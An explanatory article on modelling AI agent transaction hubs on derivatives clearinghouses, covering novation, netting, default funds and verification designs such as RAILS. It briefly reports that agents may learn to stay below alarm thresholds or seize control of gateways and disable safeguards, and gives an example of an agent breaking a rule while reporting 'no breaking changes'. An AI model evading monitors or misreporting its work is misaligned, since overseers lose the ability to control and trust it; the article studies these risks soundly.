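# Central clearing as a model for routing transactions between AI agents

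## What clearinghouses do, and why they are proposed as a model for AI agents

A clearinghouse, which regulators also call a central counterparty, stands between the two sides of a financial trade. Once two firms have agreed on a trade, the clearinghouse becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, and owes each of them what the other would have owed. If one firm fails, the clearinghouse still has to pay the other. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments made clearing compulsory for a large part of the derivatives market. Since 2025, several researchers have suggested that the transactions of AI agents (software that orders, pays and hires on someone's behalf) should also pass through supervised intermediaries.

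### What went wrong in 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat, an interest rate, or whether a company repays its debts. A farmer can use one to fix the price of next year's harvest, and a speculator can take the other side. The credit default swap, the kind of derivative that did the most damage in 2008, works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Firms mostly traded swaps "over the counter", meaning that two firms negotiated privately with no exchange or clearinghouse in between. Such a contract can run for years, and each firm depends on the other staying solvent throughout.

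American International Group (AIG), a US insurer, sold this kind of protection on mortgage-related securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found in 2011 that no rule required AIG to set capital aside. When the housing market collapsed, AIG could not pay. Each buyer knew what AIG owed it, but not what AIG owed everyone else. The inquiry also found that AIG's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, did not recognise the risk in the swaps (Insurance Journal, 2011). On 16 September 2008 the US government lent AIG $85 billion in exchange for 79.9% of the company (*Mitigating Risk in OTC Markets*).

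The investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt the day before. It had 900,000 derivative positions, according to *Lehman Examiner Punted on Valuation* (Partnoy, 2010). A month before the collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures those contracts created. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that millions of contracts between large institutions, "unseen and unknown" in an unregulated market, added to the panic and helped bring about the government rescues.

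Hidden contracts were only part of the trouble. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in 2009 that regulators had no authority to make all market participants report their trades. The inquiry was harsher on supervisors in general, finding that in many areas they had ample power and chose not to use it. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the remedy, because a clearinghouse can give a supervisor a list of who owes what to whom, but the supervisor still has to read it and act.

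In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on four measures for over-the-counter derivatives. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, sets them out in *Derivatives Markets and Central Counterparties*. Firms should report every contract to a central database called a trade repository. They should clear all standardised contracts through central counterparties, and trade them on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate. For contracts that are not centrally cleared, they should hold more capital and post a minimum amount of collateral.

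The United States enacted its share in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Three weeks earlier, Gensler (2010), the head of the US derivatives regulator, had described the bill in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* as the first comprehensive regulation of the over-the-counter market. The European Union followed in 2012 with the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR). Both laws require firms within their scope to take a contract to a clearinghouse once the authorities have listed its class. Neither law requires all contracts to be cleared. A clearinghouse needs uniform terms so that it can value each contract regularly and find someone to take over a failed member's contracts. The GAO had already warned that customised credit default swaps generally lacked such terms.

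Yadav and Younger (2025), writing about a newer US mandate to clear most government bond trades, say central counterparties make a trading partner's default less likely and less costly. They also find that clearing imposes costs on market participants and makes the market more dependent on a small number of institutions. As of November 2026, the FSB listed 14 clearinghouses as systemically important in more than one jurisdiction.

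### Agents that buy from agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI agents from chatbots by their direct interaction with the world, and from ordinary software by their ability to work from incomplete instructions. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) counts an agent's activity as a transaction when it creates an obligation, which includes paying for data, routing an order or requesting settlement, but not merely explaining a risk report. According to *Agentic Payments* (2026), a study by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, payments that agents plan or trigger have a low market share and are mostly at an early stage, though the technology already shows signs of concentrating on a few protocols, interfaces and platforms.

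A protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that lets systems from different makers work together. Two protocols come up repeatedly in this subject. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, connects an agent to tools such as a database, a calendar or a booking system. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, connects an agent to other agents, including those built by other firms. Neither performs the functions of a clearinghouse. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) treats A2A as purely a messaging protocol and proposes adding identities and payments to it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls such protocols necessary but not sufficient, because large markets of agents also need authentication and billing.

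Suppose a furniture maker needs forty tables moved from Gdańsk to Lyon. Its buying agent hires a haulier's freight agent for €1,800. The freight agent pays a third firm's data agent €2 for information on road closures. All this takes seconds, and nobody reads any of it before the lorry leaves. The furniture maker has a contract with the haulier but none with the data firm, and may not know the data firm exists. If the data agent reports a closed road as open, the tables arrive late, and the three firms have to work out who owes what from their separate logs.

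As in the derivatives market of 2008, each firm in this chain sees only the links it is party to. The freight job is over in days, though, whereas a swap can leave two firms exposed to each other for years.

### Eight things a hub could do

A hub is an intermediary through which transactions between agents pass. For the tables, it could:

- identify the parties, by tying each agent to a firm that answers for it
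- check before acting, for instance by refusing a booking above the sum that the furniture maker authorised
- record who ordered what from whom, and when
- net, which means offsetting debts so that firms with many jobs between them pay only the difference
- guarantee, by paying the haulier if the furniture maker goes bankrupt
- judge performance, by deciding whether the tables came on time and whether the road data were right
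- reverse, by cancelling the booking and returning the money
- halt, by stopping one agent or all of them

One institution doesn't have to perform all these functions. The G20 leaders wanted every derivative recorded but only standardised ones centrally cleared, so supervisors can see some contracts that no clearinghouse guarantees. Identification can also be provided separately. Under a proposal in AI Frontiers, which would need no new law, agents would register with a third party a profile that counterparties could consult or ignore. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a Bank of England staff blog post giving the author's own views, considers using payment networks to cap, flag or cut off agents' spending. The networks would check and halt payments without guaranteeing anything to either party.

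Functions also differ in how much they depend on wide adoption. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID for an agent is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas tools for overseeing an agent or undoing its mistakes help even when few others have adopted them. If so, a routing requirement (a rule that specified agent transactions must go through a hub) has a stronger case for identification than for spending checks, because the furniture maker can limit its own agent's spending without anyone else's cooperation.

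### Who wants to route agents through hubs

The most explicit proposal for an AI agent clearinghouse is the essay *Trust at Machine Speed* (Chiu, 2025). Chiu's model is the London bank clerks of the 1770s, who began meeting in a tavern to exchange cheques instead of walking from bank to bank. The clearinghouse would verify agents and their authority, watch their negotiations for misunderstandings, and oversee settlement. The essay does not propose that it take over anyone's debts. *RAILS* (2026), a clearing design for agent commerce, is closer to finance and draws on the economic literature on central counterparties.

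*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), raises a different concern, arguing that artificial general intelligence (a system able to do any task that people routinely do) may first appear as a network of narrower agents that delegate work to one another and buy one another's skills. Tests of each agent alone would miss it. The paper therefore proposes governing the market where the agents meet and separating it from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Every channel in or out would be defined in advance, monitored and gated. Agents would reach outside data only through vetted gateways, which check each request before it takes effect, and people would approve payments and other outputs before they had any effect in the real world.

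A central directory would hold a cryptographic identifier for every agent in the market, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, and no agent could enter without one. Firewalls would divide the market into sub-markets. An agent that runs code could not directly call an agent that holds data; its request would have to pass through a monitored, deliberately slow gateway. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to warning signs, such as a jump in transactions between agents, first by slowing or charging the agents concerned and, in extreme cases, by pausing all non-essential activity. For the tables, this could mean a gateway between the freight agent and the data agent, and a person approving the €1,800, though it is less clear whether anyone would also want to approve the €2.

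Of the eight functions listed, this plan is strong on identifying, checking, recording and halting. It also includes AI judges to decide whether an agent has done its task, deposits that a misbehaving agent forfeits, and insurance. No central institution becomes a party to the agents' contracts, so the plan lacks the two functions most typical of a derivatives clearinghouse, netting and the mutual guarantee. Much of what people call clearing for agents is closer to checking identities and blocking transactions than to what a derivatives clearinghouse does.

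Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single general intelligence, because overseers can regulate visible exchanges between agents instead of opaque reasoning inside one model. This advantage depends on the exchanges being visible and on overseers keeping up with them, and the same paper gives reasons to doubt both. Advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, and the volume of transactions may overwhelm the people who are supposed to approve them. The researchers also warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could gain control of the directory and the gateways, then switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. The plan is for a future network, and many of its parts are not yet fully developed.

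*Virtual Agent Economies*, from largely the same team, gives an argument for making this compulsory. Tomašev and colleagues ask how permeable the border between an agent economy and the human one should be. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in the US stock market, and in a permeable agent economy a similar crash could spill over into ordinary business. A perfectly sealed agent economy would be useless, because its freight agents, for example, could never send a lorry. Permeability results from everybody's choices together, so no single firm can set it. One remedy they mention is a law against transactions with unregistered agents, the closest thing in these papers to the clearing requirement of the Dodd-Frank Act.

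*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a separation of powers as a remedy for the "logic monopoly", in which an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. The design has three hubs. A Rules Hub automatically rejects any proposed task that breaks the system's rules. In a Task Hub, agents apply for jobs and agree who does what, while the hub tracks which steps depend on which. A Logging Hub records agents' communications, with signatures from secure hardware, so that investigators can trace a violation and penalise the agent responsible. Before entering, agents must be registered under a human owner and undergo adversarial tests, and outside models must work through a wrapper that imposes the same controls. The paper leaves it to future experiments to test whether the design governs agents any better. Ruan has an interest in the design, which runs on the NETX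 token, because Ruan works for the NetX Foundation. Ruan concedes that a single company could in principle manage its own agents without a blockchain.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an even stricter rule, under which all economic activity by agents would go through formally specified contracts. Autonomous agents could not take on tasks that resist formal specification, such as open-ended creative work. Clearinghouses have long had a similar difficulty with customised swaps. A standard form can cover an order for "forty tables in Lyon by Thursday" but not a request to "find us a better supplier".

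### More governable, or easier to break?

Experience in finance offers only limited guidance on whether hubs would make agents easier to govern or create new single points of failure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the instruments for protecting the financial system as a whole focus on human failure, not on failures that emerge between agents. One such failure is correlated behaviour, in which different firms' agents, with similar models and overlapping training data, converge on the same strategy without colluding. In the mathematical models of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), dividing up the network of agents affects how a fault spreads, but only preventing the fault or reducing the agents' common exposure changes the minimum level of systemic risk.

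A hub could detect ten thousand freight agents misreading the same road closure in the same minute and stop them, but it could not make the agents less alike. If it screened every booking with a single AI model, that model's flaws would become another risk shared by all the bookings.

The harm a hub's failure would cause depends on what firms rely on it for. If a directory goes down for an afternoon, the furniture maker cannot vet a new haulier until evening. If a guarantor runs out of money, the haulier may go unpaid for a job it has done, and firms that never dealt with the furniture maker may have to cover part of the loss.

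## Replacing many debts with one: novation, netting and guarantees

A clearinghouse can pay what a failed firm owed because it changes the contract at the start, collects money from both sides every day, and shares any remaining loss among the surviving firms.

### From trade to default

Pirrong (2009), in *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets*, describes how a clearinghouse confirms the details of a trade and then replaces the contract between buyer and seller with two new ones. In one, the clearinghouse buys from the seller, and in the other it sells to the buyer. The buyer and seller then have no claim on each other. This substitution, called novation, lets strangers trade without checking each other's finances.

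Only clearing members, mostly banks and brokers, deal with the clearinghouse directly. Everyone else trades through a member, which is liable to the clearinghouse for its customers' losses. Each member posts collateral, known as initial margin, when it takes on a contract. At least once a day, the clearinghouse revalues every contract at the current market price. If a member has promised to sell cattle at 100 and the price rises to 104, it must pay the clearinghouse 4 now instead of when the contract matures. Because of these daily payments (variation margin), the initial margin only has to cover what a defaulting member's contracts might lose between its last payment and the moment the clearinghouse has replaced or closed them.

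A member that cannot meet a margin call is in default. According to Squire (2013), in *Clearinghouses and the Rapid Resolution of Bankrupt Financial Firms*, its open contracts then end immediately. The clearinghouse offsets the winning contracts against the losing ones and sells the member's collateral if there is a shortfall. Suppose the shortfall is €100 million. The usual order in which the money comes in, with invented amounts, is:

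1. the failed member's margin, €70 million
2. the failed member's own payment into the default fund, a pool to which all members contribute, €10 million
3. a slice of the clearinghouse's own capital, €5 million
4. the other members' payments into the default fund, €15 million
5. if the fund runs out, further calls on the surviving members

The surviving members lose €15 million here, and some of them may never have traded with the firm that failed. Pirrong compares the arrangement to a mutual insurance company.

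### Three debts through one hub

Suppose the furniture maker (A) owes the haulier (B) €100 for transport. The haulier owes the data firm (C) €90 for road data, and the data firm owes the furniture maker €80 for desks. The gross debts come to €270. Netting between pairs of firms removes nothing, because no two of them owe each other money. If a hub takes over all three debts by novation, each firm has a single counterparty:

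| Firm | Owes the hub | Hub owes it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, furniture maker | €100 | €80 | pays €20 |
| B, haulier | €90 | €100 | receives €10 |
| C, data firm | €80 | €90 | receives €10 |

The hub collects €20 and pays out €20. Its books balance as long as everyone pays and all the debts go through the same hub, because each debt is one firm's liability and another's asset. The savings from netting can be large. *The Economics of Central Clearing* (Menkveld and Vuillemey, 2021) cites an estimate by Fleming and Keane of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that central clearing of US government bonds would reduce the amounts due by about $330 billion, or 60%.

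A hub can achieve much of this without becoming anyone's debtor. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (Fleischman and Buchman, 2026) proposes a protocol, Cycles, that looks for loops of debt and cancels the amount common to every link. In the example that amount is €80. A then still owes B €20 and B still owes C €10, so €30 is outstanding instead of €20, but no firm has acquired a new debtor. Fleischman and Buchman, whose company is developing Cycles, cite a Slovenian system that has offset debts between ordinary businesses nationally for decades.

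Another method, trade compression, would shorten the remaining chain so that A owes €10 to B and €10 to C. C would then depend on A's solvency instead of B's, which it may not want. *TradeMech* (2026) criticises compression because it changes who bears the risk of whose default and still nets less than a clearinghouse does.

Novation has an advantage over both once a firm goes bankrupt. Squire explains that under US bankruptcy law, a creditor may set off what it owes a bankrupt firm against what that firm owes it, but only if both debts are between the same two parties. In 2009 a court refused to enforce an agreement for a three-way setoff. Cancelling loops works well among solvent firms, but if B fails before anyone has cancelled the loop, A has to pay its full €100 into B's bankruptcy, and C has to queue for its €90. With novation, B's claim and B's debt are both with the hub, which can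 set one against the other.

### Netting moves losses to other creditors

That protection comes at the expense of the bankrupt firm's other creditors. In Squire's example, A owes B $100 and B owes C $100. B also has $200 of other assets and $300 of other debts, and it goes bankrupt. Without a clearinghouse, A pays its $100 to the bankruptcy estate, which then has $300 of assets and $400 of debts, so every creditor gets 75 cents on the dollar. C receives $75 and the others receive $225. With a clearinghouse, A's $100 goes to C, which is paid in full. The other creditors share the remaining $200, which is $25 less than before, while the total loss to all creditors is still $100.

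Squire credits this objection to Pirrong and to Mark Roe, another legal scholar, and accepts it. Netting gives creditors inside the clearinghouse first claim on the money that other members owe the failed firm. In a larger example of Pirrong's, the shift is $133.3 million.

Advocates of clearing can reply that the members are big financial firms whose failure would do the most damage, so it is better for others to bear the loss. Pirrong and Roe answer that the outside creditors also include financial firms, such as money market funds, one of which collapsed in 2008 after lending heavily to Lehman. The guarantee can also shift losses from customers to members. In another of Pirrong's examples, when a dealer fails, the other dealers have to replace 4,000 contracts in an uncleared market and 10,000 in a cleared one, because clearing also requires them to cover the failed dealer's customers.

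Pirrong also points out that lenders who know they will rank behind the clearinghouse can charge more interest, which softens the objection. They can do so only when a loan comes up for renewal, so the creditors who lose most are those who have already made long-term loans.

Squire's own reply is that clearing speeds up payment. In an ordinary bankruptcy, unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims, so none of them can get a final payment until the trustee (the official who winds up the firm) has established every claim. A clearinghouse can pay C at once. The trustee then has fewer claims to sort out, so the outside creditors may also be paid sooner, though they receive less. After Lehman failed, clearinghouses resolved its futures and options within a week, and one clearinghouse wound down more than 66,000 of Lehman's swaps in under a month. Four years later, the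 bankruptcy estate still held $14.3 billion in restricted cash. In a closed loop, netting works even if the clearinghouse itself is insolvent, because the members can still cancel what they owe it against what it owes them.

This is a good reply, though the Lehman comparison probably overstates the benefit of clearing, because the cleared contracts were also more standardised and would have been easier to unwind anyway. Squire doesn't claim that faster payment alone justifies the clearing requirement.

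For a hub between agents, the outside creditors would be people such as the haulier's drivers, its landlord and the garage that services its lorries. They would struggle to charge more to make up for ranking lower in an insolvency. But the argument about speed may be stronger for agents than for banks. If a failed haulier owes €2 to each of ten thousand data agents, examining the claims one by one could cost more than they are worth. A hub could give the trustee one total instead.

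### What agents owe each other

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* gives the example of an agent that buys market data from one agent and analysis from another, pays a third to execute a trade and stores the record with a fourth. The money owed for such services is well suited to netting because it is all in the same unit and agents that serve one another all day will run up debts in both directions.

Netting needs debts that last long enough to be offset, but some agent payments never become debts. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a payment protocol called x402. A server answers a request with a price, the client sends the request again with a signed payment, and the server settles the payment before releasing the data, which leaves no debt to net. A hub could save on transfers by asking suppliers to wait until evening and then settling the difference, but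 each supplier would then be giving credit for a day, and the hub would have created the risk that its guarantee is supposed to cover.

Promised work is harder to net. Pirrong's dealers can net because a dealer that has bought 1,000 contracts and sold 500 of the same contract has a net position of 500. If the haulier owes a trip to Lyon and another firm owes it a translation of customs papers, one obligation can't be subtracted from the other. Even two trips from Gdańsk to Lyon would cancel only if the customers did not care which lorry came, when it came or what it carried. Once both jobs are done, the prices can be netted like any other money owed.

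Netting cannot undo the leak of a secret. If the data agent passes the furniture maker's customer list to a competitor, no opposing claim makes the list confidential again. A court might award damages, which can be offset because they are money, but someone must first put a figure on them. Hua and colleagues note that privacy harm, unlike an unauthorised transfer, has no agreed monetary measure.

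Novation causes a different problem. A hub that took over the freight contract would owe the furniture maker a delivery to Lyon, but it has no lorries to make one. Derivatives clearinghouses seldom face this problem because most of what they owe is money. Even among futures, which are often for physical goods, only about 3% end in delivery, according to a Chicago Mercantile Exchange guide that Squire cites. The hub could hire another haulier, but it would have to pay the going rate for a lorry at a day's notice. More realistically, it would take over only the payment. The furniture maker would owe the hub €1,800, the hub would owe the haulier €1,800 once the tables arrived, and the haulier would still be responsible for delivering them.

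Daily revaluation would also be of little use, because forty tables in a lorry outside Dresden have no market price from which a hub could calculate a margin call. But the job takes only a few days, so the hub could hold the full €1,800 from the start. That would protect the haulier against the furniture maker's bankruptcy without a default fund. It would not compensate the furniture maker for missing a trade fair because the tables came late.

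### What a guarantee should cost

Menkveld and Vuillemey begin their survey of 124 papers from the premise that nobody would need a clearinghouse in perfect markets, because it would only divide up the same cash flows differently. The case for clearing therefore has to rest on a specific market imperfection that clearing might address, either through netting or by insuring against a trading partner's default.

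Pirrong's case for the insurance starts from firms that buy derivatives to protect themselves. They lose most from a default because it comes when they need the payout. For example, a bondholder who has bought protection against a company's bankruptcy needs the seller to be solvent when the company fails. This argument is weaker for ordinary agent commerce. An unpaid €1,800 is a nuisance to the haulier, but it doesn't usually coincide with a loss that the payment was meant to cover.

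A clearinghouse also has to understand the risks it is insuring. Pirrong separates the risk in a member's contracts from the risk in the rest of its business. Lehman, for example, defaulted on its swaps because of losses on other investments, chiefly mortgage securities. Yet a traditional clearinghouse requires the same margin from two members with the same contracts, even if one is much closer to failure. The weaker member therefore pays too little for its guarantee and has a reason to trade more. Members may also know better than the clearinghouse what a complicated contract is worth. If they can choose which trades to clear, as dealers could at the clearinghouse SwapClear, they can clear those whose risk it has underestimated and keep the rest.

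Pirrong argues that in an uncleared market, many dealers monitor each other with their own money at stake. A clearinghouse saves them from duplicating that work, but it also gives them less reason to monitor, and its own staff gain little from doing it better. He concludes that clearing suits simple, frequently traded contracts, but for complex ones it can be worse than no clearing.

The first clearinghouse for derivatives, which opened in Le Havre in 1882 for coffee futures, seems to be evidence to the contrary. Vuillemey's *The Value of Central Clearing* finds that it shifted European coffee trade towards Le Havre and brought in new traders. Data on individual traders suggest that it also reduced adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager. But coffee futures were simple contracts on a widely traded good, where Pirrong would expect clearing to work.

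Some of what agents sell, such as an hour of computing time, resembles coffee, while a custom piece of analysis is closer to an exotic swap. The hub also cannot easily see which AI model a freight agent uses, what instructions it has, or whether either changed last night, though the firm that runs the agent knows. Two agents with identical records would post the same margin even if one had since moved to a cheaper model. Insurers price from past losses, but last year's losses may come from a system that is no longer in use.

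*RAILS*, the clearing design for agent commerce, avoids part of this problem by dividing the clearinghouse's work between a protocol and the institutions that hold the money. The protocol would determine how much collateral an agent must post, when it has defaulted and what it forfeits. The institutions would set the size of the default fund, each participant's contribution and the order in which losses are absorbed. To do so, they would still need to know how often agents fail and how much those failures cost.

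### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues set out in *Quantifying Trust*, is the nearest existing attempt at a guarantee. Three of the six researchers work for companies in agent commerce. The standard combines escrow, in which a third party holds the fee until the work has passed a check, with optional insurance, in which an underwriter promises compensation under terms fixed in advance. It has no novation, netting or default fund.

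Escrow is enough if the customer risks only the fee, as with a report or a set of slides, but not if the agent needs the customer's money to do the job. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for an agreed fee of $2, which goes into escrow. The underwriter offers to insure the $10 for a premium of $0.20 if the firm behind the agent posts $1 of collateral. If both sides accept, the $10 is released once the user's assistant and either the user or the underwriter approve. An evaluator then compares the bank receipt with the signed agreement. If the exchange failed in a way the policy covers, the user can claim the loss up to the policy's limit, and the firm may forfeit its collateral. If either side refuses the terms, the job can go ahead only if the user explicitly accepts the whole risk.

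Hua and colleagues tested the insurance in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The sums at stake varied widely, with a median of about $55, and on average a job had a 15% chance of failing and losing the whole sum. The underwriter estimated that chance and set the collateral on an S-shaped curve, from almost nothing for safe jobs to nearly the full amount for risky ones. The premium was then:

premium = estimated chance of failure × (sum at stake − collateral) × (1 + loading)

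The loading is the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. If $100 is at stake, the estimated chance of a loss is 15% and the collateral is $50, the premium is $7.50 with no loading and $9 with a loading of 20%. Simulated users bought cover if it cost less than the loss they expected, which they estimated from a noisy memory of 100 past jobs. The more collateral the underwriter asked for, the less willing the firms behind the agents were to post it. When a firm refused, the user went ahead uninsured half the time.

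With perfect estimates and no loading, users insured 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61% compared with a market without insurance, but the underwriter lost 1,412. With a loading of 10%, the underwriter made a profit of 3,419. At a loading of 100%, users insured only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. Across all loadings, the scheme prevented 12% to 23% of failures, because some risky jobs did not go ahead after the underwriter asked for collateral.

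The measure of users' losses leaves out the premiums they paid, so the 61% reduction overstates what they saved. The deficit at zero loading is mostly due to chance. By the paper's formula, an underwriter with perfect estimates and no loading breaks even on average, and the simulation used one fixed random seed. A bad run could still ruin an underwriter with no margin, so the advice to charge a loading is sound, but the 1,412 figure is little help in deciding how large it should be.

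The most telling result comes from an underwriter that fails to recognise any of the risky jobs. It estimates every risk at zero, so it charges no premium. Users insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost 67,483. Users' losses fell furthest, by as much as 91%, when risks were badly underestimated, because the simulated underwriter keeps paying claims after its money has run out. A real underwriter would stop paying, leaving users with worthless cover.

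Hua and colleagues call the simulation intentionally minimal and do not present its failure rates as realistic. They say the bottleneck is risk modelling, not settlement mechanics, and they ask for measurements of how often agents fail at different tasks, with different tools and under pressure. Even good averages would not show how often agents fail together, and the simulation leaves this out too, because its jobs fail independently. Agents built on the same model can fail together. If ten thousand freight agents misread the same road closure, the underwriter would receive all the claims at once. A default fund might do no better, since many of the firms that have to top it up could be running the same model and facing losses of their own.

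## Deciding whether an agent did what it promised

A clearinghouse rarely has to investigate a default, because a margin payment is due at a set hour and the clearinghouse can see whether it arrived. By contrast, a hub that held the furniture maker's €1,800 until delivery would have to find out whether forty undamaged tables reached Lyon on time. Before releasing the €2 for the road data, it would have to find out whether the road was open.

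A valid authorisation and a valid payment don't show that an agent did what it promised. In an example from *RAILS*, a user lets a shopping agent spend up to $60 at approved shops on a 100-watt laptop charger. The agent buys the 65-watt version for $45 from an approved shop, which delivers what the agent ordered. A chargeback, in which the card network takes money back from the seller, doesn't help the user because the seller did nothing wrong. Mastercard also acknowledges that what a user technically authorised can differ from what the user intended.

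### How the credit derivatives market decides

The closest parallel in finance is the credit default swap, because somebody has to decide whether the borrower has defaulted. A bankruptcy is easy to establish, but some of these contracts also pay out when a borrower restructures its debts, which is easier to dispute. Firms used to settle the contracts among themselves. O'Malia, who heads the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, writes in *A Cornerstone of CDS Clearing* (2024) that this often led to disputes and inconsistent outcomes. A clearinghouse could not work that way, because it might have to pay one member for a default that another member denied.

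The market therefore introduced the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees in 2009, partly to make central clearing possible (ISDA 2025). Up to ten dealers and five investment firms vote on each committee, according to their website, and clearinghouses observe but don't vote. Firms may not send the people who run their credit default swap business. Under the rules that ISDA (2012) described, a ruling that a default had occurred needed 12 of 15 votes, and the question went to external review if it fell short.

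Complaints continued despite these precautions. *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults* reports that some voting firms may own the contracts they rule on. In 2024, a review commissioned by ISDA recommended that the committees add independent members and explain their important decisions. A governance committee created in July 2025 can change the rules but has no part in individual rulings.

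Deliberating over a default is worth fifteen firms' time because their ruling settles every standard swap on that borrower, whereas a ruling on the tables would settle only one freight job.

### RAILS, step by step

RAILS is a design for deciding, largely by machine, whether an agent did what it promised. In its main worked example, a company hires a coding agent for $1,500 to fix a bug that charges some customers twice, and the agent's provider posts $500 as collateral.

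Before work starts, both sides sign an obligation. It sets out the task, the deadline, the tests that the work must pass and what the agent may not do, such as adding outside software without approval. It also sets the weakest kind of evidence on which the hub may release the fee. RAILS sorts evidence into six classes:

- the agent's own report
- a report that the agent has cryptographically signed, which proves who made the claim but not that it is true
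- a signed statement from a third-party witness
- a signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the outcome
- an attestation, meaning a record from secure hardware or a similarly protected system
- a mathematical proof that a computation was correct

Each class outranks those listed above it, except that witnesses and receipts are not ranked against each other. In the example, releasing the fee requires at least an attestation.

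The agent fixes the fault but adds an outside software library without asking. Its report reads "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." This report goes into an evidence record with the code changes, the test logs, a security scan and a human reviewer's comment. Six verifiers examine the record, and each gives a verdict, a confidence level and a list of the evidence it relied on.

| Verifier | Verdict | Evidence relied on | Does it count? |
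|---|---|---|---|
| Check that changes stay within the agreed files | pass | code changes | yes |
| Check for unapproved outside software | fail | code changes | yes |
| Check of test results | pass | test log, security scan | yes |
| AI judge | pass | code changes, task description, agent's report | no |
| Check of the agent's authority | pass | code changes | yes |
| Human reviewer | pass | code changes | yes |

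A verdict is only as strong as the weakest item behind it. In the standard version of RAILS, its weight is:

weight = verifier's reliability score × (1 if every item it relied on meets the minimum, otherwise 0)

The AI judge believed the agent's report. Because it also listed that report as evidence, its verdict has a weight of zero.

The resulting decision is that the agent did the task but broke a rule, the provider is at fault, and removing the library will cost $200. Under the settlement instruction, the institution holding the money must release $1,300, keep back $200 and hold the collateral. The instruction is provisional for 24 hours, during which either side can appeal. It then becomes final if the evidence meets the minimum, confidence is above an agreed threshold and no serious disagreement between verifiers remains. If even a human arbiter cannot resolve a dispute, the job ends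 as "unverifiable", without a decision.

The central guarantee is that no financially material settlement relies on evidence below the agreed minimum. In the paper's notation, this is Emit(S) ⟹ cls(B) ⪰ φ, meaning that if the system issues a settlement instruction S, the class of the evidence B behind it is at least the minimum φ. The paper acknowledges that the proof follows immediately from the definitions. It also assumes that the system classifies the evidence correctly, that verifiers honestly list what they used, and that the parties set the minimum they intended.

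A verdict can satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong. The human reviewer looked at strong evidence and missed the prohibited library, and that verdict counted. An automatic check caught the library because someone had written down the prohibition. RAILS normally decides by weighted majority, but in this example one "fail" on the broken rule overrides four passes. That is sensible for an explicit prohibition, but a working hub would need a clear rule for when a single failure is decisive.

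RAILS would create a separate obligation at each link in a chain of agents. If bad road data delayed the tables, the hub would judge the haulier's delivery and the data firm's information separately. How to divide the blame between them is still an open problem, according to the paper.

### Separating the decision from the money

RAILS would only decide whether an agent did what it promised, leaving the money with institutions such as payment networks and escrow services. The paper presents this as a way to work with these institutions without replacing them or taking on their financial risks.

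Credit default swaps already separate judging from paying somewhat, since committees rule on defaults and clearinghouses pay. The separation is useful because an insurer that judges its own customers' claims has a reason to reject them. But a body that only issues decisions may lose nothing when it is wrong, whereas a clearinghouse that demands too little margin may lose some of its own capital. The guarantee in RAILS does not cover whether the collateral is large enough or whether the hub takes it from the right firm.

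A judge may also have no money at stake and still not be neutral. The paper contrasts RAILS with a protocol whose evaluator earns fees in the market it judges. Its authors, Adrian de Valois-Franklin and Alex Bogdan, work for Evolutionairy AI and have their own staged commercial plan, starting with a reliability score for AI outputs that would also serve as a verifier on the panel. A firm that both ran the panel and supplied one of its verifiers would have an interest in that verifier's reputation.

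### What the RAILS tests measured

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the design on 180 synthetic cases in 48 scenarios. Nine AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral judged whether an agent had done its job, first alone and then as a verifier inside RAILS.

Working alone, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work that was supported only by the agent's own report. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved the most, and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 43.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude approved none, but these four models also approved only 41.7% to 50% of the legitimate work.

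The strict models were no better at telling sound work from defective work. Thirty of the cases came in matched pairs with the same task, fix and wording, differing only in whether the work was sound. The strict models refused the honest version as often as the defective one, because nothing in the text distinguished the two. When the evidence included an attested log listing the failed tests, all nine models caught every defect. The spread from 0% to 96.7% therefore reflects how each model treats an unsupported claim more than how well it can assess work.

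RAILS passed no defective work, whichever model served as judge. This follows from the rule that the hub never pays on an agent's word alone, so it won't pay for work without other evidence, whether the work is defective or honest. In a set of cases where only an informal note revealed the defect, RAILS again passed nothing, but only because it left those cases undecided. Claude Opus 4.8, which could use the note, flagged all but one of those defects.

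A separate simulation measured how many transactions such a hub would let through. When every transaction required at least an attestation, none passed. When the minimum rose with the sum at stake, so that small jobs could clear on cheaper signed evidence, 40.7% passed. Jobs accounting for 99.9% of the money still needed an attestation or better.

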